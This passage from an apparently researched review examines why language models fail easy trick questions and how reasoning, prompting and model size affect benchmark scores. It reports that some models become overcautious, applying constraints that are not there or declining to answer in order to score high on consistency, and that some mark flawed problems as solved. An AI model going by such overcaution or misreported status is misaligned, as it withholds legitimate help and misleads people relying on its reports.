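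A weaker cue also seems to mislead models less. On HOB, accuracy rose from 70% on versions with a strong cue to 84% on versions with a weak one. Some of that rise may come from flawed questions, because in the published example these versions give the distance to the car wash without saying that the speaker wants the car washed. Walking is then a reasonable answer when the distance is short.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

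Models that recommend walking usually have the knowledge that a car wash needs a car. When Jo responded to Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself at least 95% of the time in the trials with no added instructions. These corrections show that the model had the knowledge, but not that it would have used it without a question that pointed out the problem.

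In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for this knowledge inside two models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal values whether a hidden constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3 14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this accuracy may come from other differences in wording, because the scenarios came from HOB, whose paired versions often differ in more than the constraint.

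They then took internal values from a prompt that stated the constraint and inserted them while the model processed a prompt that left it out. This raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4 in Qwen3 14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3 14B could therefore use the information when it was strong enough. In GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier could detect the constraint at a point where changing the values barely affected the answer.

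*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models object to tasks that cannot work, using SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 such tasks padded with numbers that invite calculation. One task is to work out how many trips a worker needs to carry 300 kg of sand in an open funnel, given the walking speed, the maximum load and the cost per trip. A model passes if it points out that the sand would fall through the funnel and does not produce a plan.

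Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 14.4% of the time and the cheaper V4 Flash 12.1%. Pro identified the problem early in about 48% of its answers, compared with 40% for Flash, but usually went on to plan the impossible task anyway. Pro's advantage over Flash was therefore larger in identifying the problem than in acting on it.

Wu and colleagues kept tasks that strong models failed and rewrote those whose trick was too easy to spot, so these rates do not measure how often such errors happen in everyday use. The same is true of scores on other test sets built from known failures.

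GLM-5.1 complied about 56% of the time after recognising a problem. The researchers report 86%, but that figure leaves out the answers in which it recognised the problem and refused. They also took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked the models only whether the underlying action was possible. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

Some newer models do well on a related test that requires engineering knowledge. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and an impossible one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible versions, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7. The ability to solve such problems did not guarantee that a model would check whether they were possible. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate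 problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible versions.

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times out of 90. In 11 of those cases, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as solved. Software that read only the final status would miss the warning. These results do not show how the models handle everyday questions like the car wash.

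### Do better prompts fix the problem?

Several studies report large gains from changing the prompt. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, and its score on the car wash question rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in the 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

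The gain depended on the rest of the prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the same instructions. When those instructions were part of a long prompt for an interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo suggests that the long prompt led it to answer first and reason afterwards.

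Wu and colleagues got the largest gains on SaliTrap by telling models to first check whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible. This raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%.

Neither Jo nor Wu and colleagues tested whether the prompts made models too cautious. Jo never asked a question to which "walk" was the right answer. Every SaliTrap task is impossible, so a model that rejected everything with a plausible reason could get a perfect score.

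Li and colleagues checked for this with CORE-100. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly improved selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its score by 0.04.

A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. R1 still handled real constraints about as well as before under this instruction, but it applied constraints that weren't there much more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. A test with only real constraints would have shown almost no change.

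The models already did well on most of CORE-100, which could partly explain the small gains. But GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve on the 16 presence questions, where it chose correctly only 47% of the time. It was already right on every other kind of constraint, so any overall gain had to come from the presence questions. Each of the four instructions raised its overall *p*_A by only 0.004, or about three percentage points on those questions.

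Extra caution does not explain every disagreement between the tests. On HOB, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of prompts it got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. Its scores rose both when the constraint applied and when it did not. On CORE-100, however, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04. The two benchmarks differ in their questions, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues could not tell which difference was responsible.

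Grading can also make a model look more cautious than it is. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to the versions without a constraint, but gave it a description of the constraint from the other version. GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Li, Krishnan and Padman report that similar prompts made ten models far more likely to apply constraints that weren't there, a much larger side effect than on CORE-100. This kind of grading could explain part of the difference.

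Yang and Wang found a similar trade-off in four models when they replaced the reply option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models to name and explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Wu and colleagues could check their own prompts for this trade-off by pairing each impossible task with a possible one, such as carrying the sand in a bucket instead of a funnel.

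## Does reasoning before answering fix what size does not?

Reasoning before answering removes some, but not all, of the errors that persist in larger models. It helps most on tasks that take several steps and less when a question contains a misleading cue. In some experiments, longer reasoning made models follow the cue more often.

It is harder to tell how much scale helps because, from late 2024, developers also trained their strongest models to reason at length. For example, o3 made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o on the trivial puzzles written by Malek and colleagues, but only o3 is a reasoning model, so scale may not explain the difference.

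*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones from seven model families. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the ordinary models. The reasoning models also tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty more often, though on two text benchmarks they planned about as often as the ordinary ones. Self-correction could keep a model from reciting a familiar answer, but it could also lead the model to abandon a right one.

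### Longer reasoning on the prize tasks

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy can fall when a model reasons for longer, as it had fallen with model size on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. They gave nine of those tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 and asked for different amounts of reasoning.

With more reasoning, accuracy mostly rose or stayed level. All three models got better at repeating a sentence without correcting its mistakes, but the amount of reasoning made little difference on the questions with an added "not".

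The exception was Memo Trap, in which a model has to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word. o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning, but Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. Only Sonnet 4 has a score without reasoning, because users cannot turn reasoning off in the two OpenAI models.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema and colleagues then wrote new tasks to find out when longer reasoning does harm. The simplest is a counting question whose answer is always two, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Between the description of the items and the question, they inserted one to five distractors, which were either statements about probabilities or pieces of code.

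They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they told the model how much to write and insisted that it use the full amount. Second, they let the model choose the length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows how accuracy changed as reasoning got longer.

| Distractors | Who set the length | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
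| Probabilities | Researchers | Nearly 100% → 85–90% | Nearly perfect throughout | No clear trend |
| Probabilities | Model | Nearly 100% → 85–90% | Slight fall, still above 90% | 70% → 30% with five distractors |
| Code | Researchers | Nearly 100% → about 80% | Rose, but stayed below Opus 4 | No clear change |

Models often considered the simple answer in their written reasoning and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. Using every number is also the shortcut behind the kiwi errors described earlier.

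R1's steep fall is weaker evidence than Opus 4's smaller one that longer reasoning hurts accuracy. A model that gets stuck on one of its five attempts will probably write more and also answer wrongly, so its longest answers would be the worst even if length did no harm. This problem does not arise when researchers set the length, and R1 showed no clear decline when they did. Similarly, on logic puzzles about who lives where, all nine models did worse on their longest attempts, but several did better when researchers asked for more reasoning.

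Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods, and also in a third version where the prompt gave a budget but said the model did not have to use all of it.

Another set of questions tests something closer to recitation, in which a model repeats the solution to a familiar problem. One question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often noted the resemblance to the birthday paradox, a well-known probability problem, and then applied its mathematics. Opus 4 and R1 did worse when the researchers requested longer reasoning. o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

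The harm depended on what the distractors were about. Remarks on philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Irrelevant details in ordinary school maths problems did no clear harm, although the researchers had chosen the most confusing ones. Extra reasoning seems to hurt mainly when the prompt contains something that looks like a harder problem.

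The researchers also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are plausible but less predictive, and its predictions got worse. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

### Tasks that get longer but not harder

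Malek and colleagues tested the opposite situation, tasks that need many steps but no insight. They wrote programs to generate word-counting exercises, logic formulas, word problems about how many apples each person has, and travel plans. They could make each task longer without making any single step harder.

In one logic task, a model gets a formula built from words such as "and", "or" and "not". It must choose which of four sets of true and false values makes the formula true, so guessing scores 25%. A formula with four levels of nesting has up to 16 basic statements, and one with twelve levels has up to 4,096. When the statements came from a list of 16, o1's accuracy fell from 100% at four levels to 73% at eight and 35% at twelve. The table gives results with a list of eight.

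| Model | Reasoning model? | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 98% | 80% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 75% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 97% | 37% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not in this test | 97% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | No | 68% | 45% | 35% |

o1 and R1 had a large lead at eight levels and almost none at twelve. The two Gemini models are the closest thing here to a comparison with and without reasoning, and the reasoning version did much worse on the shortest formulas. Each score comes from a small number of formulas, so differences of a few points mean little.

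Accumulated slips can explain much of this decline. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, a model completes a hundred steps correctly about 37% of the time. If reasoning lets it correct half of its slips, the success rate rises to 61%. With a 0.1% chance of a slip, it succeeds 90% of the time over a hundred steps, but only 37% of the time over a thousand. Reasoning can therefore make a model reliable on longer tasks, but not on tasks of every length.

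Slips cannot explain the car wash error, because that question takes only a step or two. A model that slips on 1% of steps should get it right about 98% of the time. When a model fails such a question repeatedly and in the same direction, a shortcut is a much more likely cause.

On long tasks, the two kinds of error can occur together. The models in Malek and colleagues' tests looked for quick ways to eliminate options, and they also often guessed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called one formula "extremely complex" and chose an answer that had roughly the right structure. When planning travel, models tried a few routes and declared the task impossible, or invented details that met the budget. These guesses work fairly well on small problems, so they count as shortcuts in the sense used here.

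Looking for a simplification can be sensible, though, even when the model gets the answer wrong. One long formula could be true only if a particular statement was true, and only one option made that statement true. o1 looked for a simplification, as a careful person would, but misread the brackets, decided that two options were correct and picked the wrong one.

The travel scores also make the models look more dependable than they were, because a model got credit if any of its five attempts succeeded. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would score about 95%. Even with this scoring, o1 fell from 100% to 75% and R1 from 55% to 5% when a plan had to cover eight of 20 cities instead of five.

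*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) also supports the view that reasoning helps models keep track of many facts. It reports that reasoning versions of models beat ordinary versions, often by large margins, on tasks that require recalling facts and following changes to them.

### When models stop following the rules

*RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, looked more closely at the change from working through a problem to guessing. Models were given a set of grammar rules and a string of symbols and asked whether the rules could produce the string. For example, if the rules allow only a colour followed by an animal, they can produce "red cat" but not "cat red". The test's grammars had up to 500 rules and its strings had up to 50 symbols, so the larger problems would be very tedious for a person.

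On a test where guessing would score 50%, o3 scored 70%, o4-mini 59% and GPT-4.1 54%. All eight models fell to about chance on the largest grammars. The models are from spring 2025.

The researchers had GPT-5 read the reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models and classify it as following the rules or guessing. The models often applied the rules to short strings, but as strings got longer, they relied more on irrelevant features such as length. A guess could still be right, as when one model correctly rejected a string for lacking a symbol that was not in the grammar.

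Doubling the length of a string multiplies the work by about eight with a standard method. But as the strings grew, the models' written reasoning peaked at roughly 10% of the permitted length and then got shorter. The hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini shortened in the same way, and Petty and colleagues infer that these models had also started to guess. This is plausible because their accuracy was falling too, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it directly.

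A better-known paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), had reported a similar pattern. On four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size, and the models reasoned less as the puzzles got harder. According to Malek and colleagues, two replies pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the experiment may not have accounted for limits on how much a model can write. One reply began as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its objections legitimate.

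The Tower of Hanoi shows why these objections matter. Moving a tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it used the same method throughout. A limit on output length would make the drop sharper, but such limits are a poor explanation for Petty and colleagues' results, because the models in that study stopped well short of their limits.

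### One model with reasoning on and off

Some recent models let users turn reasoning on or off. Comparing the same model in both modes is a better test than comparing o3 with GPT-4o, because the size and training data stay the same.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 trick questions in 20 categories, all meant to be easy for people. One asks whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock where you want your boat repaired. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tests letter-level tasks, such as deciding whether a word reads the same backwards.

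| Task | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Trick questions | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Palindromes | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Reasoning improves scores on trick questions only slightly. Simply translating the questions into Chinese raised Opus 4.6's score by six points, twice as much as turning on reasoning did. Tang did not include versions without the trick, so a model could do well just by being cautious, as Li and colleagues showed with hidden constraints.

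Reasoning seemed to help most with questions about what a speaker really means. Scores in that category rose by 33 points for Opus 4.6 and 27 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on everyday physics, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on exactly what a phrase refers to. Tang suggests that reasoning sometimes led the models to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

These category results are much less certain than they look. The paper reports ten runs per question in one place, but its total of 300 answers per model implies three. The published changes are also consistent with three runs, which would give 15 answers per category. A 27-point drop would then be a change in only four answers, one more than if a model went from always right to always wrong on a single question.

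Several errors remained with reasoning on. Every model failed the same three questions on every attempt. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored only 40% on questions about what someone can see from where they are. On questions like the one about the boat, the eight models averaged 40%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored zero, so the other six, including the two that reasoned at length, averaged about 53%.

Qwen3.6's drop in accuracy on palindromes is better supported, since it was measured on 800 words and random strings and amounts to about 53 extra mistakes. Not every model got worse, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well with reasoning on or off on the tasks it had nearly mastered. Size had a clearer effect in the same study. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5 models counted the letters in a string correctly 70% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion. These mistakes are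 mostly not shortcut errors, because models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to identify.

Turning on reasoning made no difference to another error, which is closer to a shortcut. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how much sources influence Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. Sources with impossible statistics influenced all four models about as much as sources with valid ones, with reasoning on or off. The models seem to have treated numbers as a sign of reliability without checking whether they could be true.

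Reasoning can also change which cues mislead a model. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did better on Hi-ToM, the test about what people in a story believe, when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. With the options present, the models often looked for reasons to support one of them instead of working through the story. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed.

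Reasoning models can also misjudge when more reasoning will help. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that going back over earlier steps hurts on factual questions but helps on arithmetic with altered rules. By default, the models did this too much on factual questions and too little on the altered arithmetic, where a memorised method is most likely to give the wrong answer.

Reasoning also helps only if it comes before the answer. In one version of Jo's test with the long product prompt, seven of 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven counted as recommending driving.

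Comparisons of the two modes may understate the effect of reasoning, because a model may still reason a little when reasoning is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes Qwen3-8B leaving its reasoning section empty but writing phrases such as "wait" in its answer. The newest leading models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

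## How often do the strongest models of late 2026 fail easy questions?

The five best models on Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy questions that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, get 2% to 4% of answers wrong. Most of these errors come from misreading pictures. On SimpleBench, a text-only test that includes trick questions, recent models from the leading developers get between 5% and 30% wrong. The designers of both tests looked for questions that are hard for models, so these rates are probably higher than a user would see on easy questions in general.

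### Sixteen right answers in a row

The exam has 544 questions in 136 question families. Each family has a starting question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Kelly and colleagues gave the questions to 18 models. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or code, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The strict score gives credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four to each of its four questions.

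The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. The lowest strict score was 18.6%.

Small error rates add up over 16 answers. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would get all 16 right with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, almost exactly the lowest score on the exam. A model can therefore get a strict score that low while answering most easy questions correctly. With repeated attempts, even the lowest-scoring model could solve more than 98% of the families.

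For Astra, the same calculation gives

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70,

but its actual score was 92.4%. Its errors must therefore cluster in a few families. The missing 7.6% is equivalent to about ten families, and a 2.2% error rate over 544 questions is equivalent to getting about 12 questions wrong every time. Two quite different patterns would fit these figures. Astra might nearly always fail one question in each of those families, as it would if a particular wording triggered a shortcut. Or it might get all four questions in each family wrong about 30% of the time, which would look more like general unreliability on that kind of task.

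Ambiguous questions could also produce clusters, because a model might interpret the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Astra lost only about ten families, so a few ambiguous questions would noticeably lower its score.

The best model gets about one in 45 single answers to easy questions wrong. It fails roughly one in thirteen question families, each of which gives it 16 chances to make a mistake. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes the one-in-thirteen figure as the share of easy questions the model fails, but it is the share of families.

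Errors do not always cluster this strongly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a similar test in which a model passes a document only if it answers all 15 questions about it correctly. Drex Max v1.1, a small model that chooses between fixed options, got 97% of answers right and passed 63% of documents, which is the pass rate expected if errors were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 99% right and passed 92%, compared with an expected 86%, although rounding could explain some of that difference.

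Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the exam, well below the best models. Selection may have raised the human average, because a starting question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly. If people's errors were independent, 90.8% would give a strict score of only 21%. Their errors probably cluster too, so they would do better than that. But the raters did not repeat the questions, so the exam doesn't show whether people or the best models are more consistent.

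### Pictures cause most of the errors

The exam has 316 questions with pictures and 228 in text alone. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. These include the 31% of all wrong answers in which a model misjudged a position, direction or path, and the 23% in which it miscounted objects. None of these visual errors is evidence that a model followed a misleading verbal cue.

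The remaining 27% gives a rough upper limit on Astra's error rate for text questions. If Astra's errors had the same mix, at most 0.6% of its answers would be errors on text questions. Text questions make up 42% of the exam, so its error rate on them would be at most about 1.4%. Astra's mix may differ, since weaker models probably produced most of the wrong answers behind the 27% figure. The rate of shortcut errors should be lower still, because some of the text errors will be slips in counting or arithmetic.

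Two categories, which together contain 21 of the 57 text families, come closest to testing for shortcuts in text. In the first, with 13 families, the model must follow a strict instruction that goes against the output it would naturally produce. Memo Trap tested the same skill with famous quotations. In the second, with eight families, the model must manipulate symbols by a rule and ignore what they mean. A separate score for these 21 families would be a better measure of shortcut errors than the overall ranking.

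Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks, probably because the model reasons from what it has already extracted from the picture. For example, one question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model that has misread a white letter as blue can reason at length about which letter comes third and still give the wrong colour.

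On text, some of the gain may come from keeping track of several steps and not from avoiding shortcuts.

### Questions that earlier models failed

As with the SaliTrap tasks, an existing model had to fail each of the exam's starting questions. In May and June 2026, the researchers tried each question four times on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd for a leading model.

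This filter raises the error rate. Suppose 1,000 easy questions include 100 that at least one of the five models got wrong. If a newer model gets 2.2% of those 100 wrong and answers the other 900 correctly, its error rate is 2.2% on the filtered set but 0.22% on the full set.

But the filter will also admit some questions because of one unlucky answer rather than a lasting difficulty. If each of the five models has a 2% chance of getting a question wrong on each try, there is a 33% chance of at least one error in the 20 tries. Newer models may do well on these questions without having improved.

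The choice of models used for filtering could also affect the rankings. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel, and OpenAI had one. If a developer's new models share weaknesses with its old ones, the panel will collect more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. That might explain part of OpenAI's lead. But Google's Flash-Lite, a cheaper and weaker model, may have accounted for many of the failures, and those questions may not be especially hard for Google's best models.

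Chance also makes the scores uncertain. With 136 families, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points for a strict score near 92% and about 3.4 for one near 80%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but it could explain differences of a few points between neighbouring models.

Google keeps 432 of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Until 15 December, it is also offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the test. If they do, scores on a new version may fall even if models have improved, so comparing scores over time would require using the same questions.

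### Trick questions in text

SimpleBench avoids the problem with pictures because all its questions are text. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it has 213 multiple-choice questions. They cover space and time, social situations and trick wording. One sample question in *Simple Bench Public* gives the average number of ice cubes that someone places in a frying pan each minute. A model that uses arithmetic to work out how many cubes are left, and ignores that ice melts in a hot pan, has made a shortcut error.

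SimpleBench scores have risen quickly. On an early version of the benchmark's site, the best of 13 models was OpenAI's o1-preview, with 41.7%. Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, and *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) reports 94.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, in figures collected on 23 November. That is close to the highest human score, 95.4%. The human average is 83.7%, but this is imprecise because only nine people took part and they answered only some of the questions.

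This is strong evidence that developers have removed most errors of the kind SimpleBench measures, but weak evidence about how they did it. Claude Fable 5.2 and o1-preview come from different companies and differ in far more than size. Developers have also had time since late 2024 to collect similar trick questions for training. A high score could come partly from excess caution, as on the hidden-constraint questions.

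The models rank very differently on the two tests. Astra, first on Humanity's First Exam, is 17th on SimpleBench with 77.3%. Claude Fable 5.2, first on SimpleBench, has a strict score of 73.7% on the exam, below the top five. One likely reason for the difference is the exam's heavy use of pictures.

The amount of reasoning may also affect scores. Copes lists an average output of 69 word-pieces per SimpleBench question for Astra and 537 for Fable 5.2. Astra may therefore have answered with little working, and its score might rise at a higher reasoning setting. But more output does not reliably mean a better score. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 14 times as much as Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, and scored less than one point higher.

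### Does an answer survive rewording?

AA-Symmetry measures whether a model answers consistently when the form of a question changes, whereas SimpleBench measures whether its answers are correct. Artificial Analysis took 120 questions and made 440 variations by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating yes/no questions. The test should detect a model that ignores the word "not", as larger models did on the beagle question, because its answer won't reverse when the question is negated.

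The current scoring, which Artificial Analysis describes for version 1.1, gives a question zero if the model's preferred option changes between versions. Otherwise it depends on how much the model's confidence moves. With *K* options and probability *p* for the preferred one, confidence above chance is

(*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*),

and the score is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest values. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% in one version of a yes/no question and 75% in another, the values are 0.9 and 0.5, so it scores 0.6.

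The test mainly covers small, fast models that choose from fixed options, so it provides little evidence about the strongest chatbots. Four of the tested models kept the same answer on 99%, 91%, 88% and 67% of the questions. Mammoth 27B scored highest, largely by consistently answering that it did not know. A model could also get a perfect score with wrong answers, for example by advising walking to the car wash in every version of the question.

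Baseten, the company behind Mammoth, also has a smaller model called Elephant 9B. The models' names suggest that Mammoth has 27 billion parameters and Elephant has 9 billion. Mammoth's symmetry score is 96 and Elephant's is 93. Both score high because they decline to answer, so the three-point difference is not good evidence that the larger model is less sensitive to wording.

### Do the larger tiers do better?

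In these tests, the closest thing to a size comparison is between a developer's more expensive model and its cheaper one. The table uses standard prices. SimpleBench scores and output lengths are from Copes.

| Model | Price per million word-pieces of output | Place on the exam's strict score | SimpleBench | Word-pieces per SimpleBench question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | 1st | 77.3% | 69 |
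| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | 2nd | 69.9% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $20 | 5th | 92.6% | 7,456 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $15 | 3rd | 94.4% | 2,385 |

OpenAI's more expensive model, Astra, did better than Sol on both tests. On the exam, its lead on a single try was only half a percentage point (97.8% against 97.3%), equivalent to about three questions. On SimpleBench, its lead was equivalent to about 16 of the 213 questions. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the SimpleBench gap, since the two models wrote similar amounts. Model size may be one reason, but the two could also differ in training data and post-training, and the test has too few questions to rule out chance.

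Google's cheaper model, Neon, finished ahead of its flagship, Carbon. Neon got 96.8% right on a single try, while Carbon's strict score was 80.5%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon is newer, produces output about twice as fast (110 word-pieces per second against 57), and is better at visual reasoning. Its speed and lower price are indirect signs that it may be the smaller model. The exam includes many pictures, so Neon's better visual reasoning could explain its lead even if both models follow verbal shortcuts equally often.

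The reasoning settings differ too. In Artificial Analysis' comparison, Neon at its highest setting produced about 15% more output per task than Carbon, but on SimpleBench it produced less than a third as much. Rojas notes that scores on the exam also depend on these settings, so a ranking of tiers partly reflects how much reasoning each model did.

Neon's 1.8-point lead over Carbon on SimpleBench is about four questions, a gap that chance could easily produce. Hydrogen, an even cheaper Gemini 4 model, scored 91.7%, less than a point below Carbon. Google's models all score so close to the highest human score that SimpleBench can show little further benefit from size.
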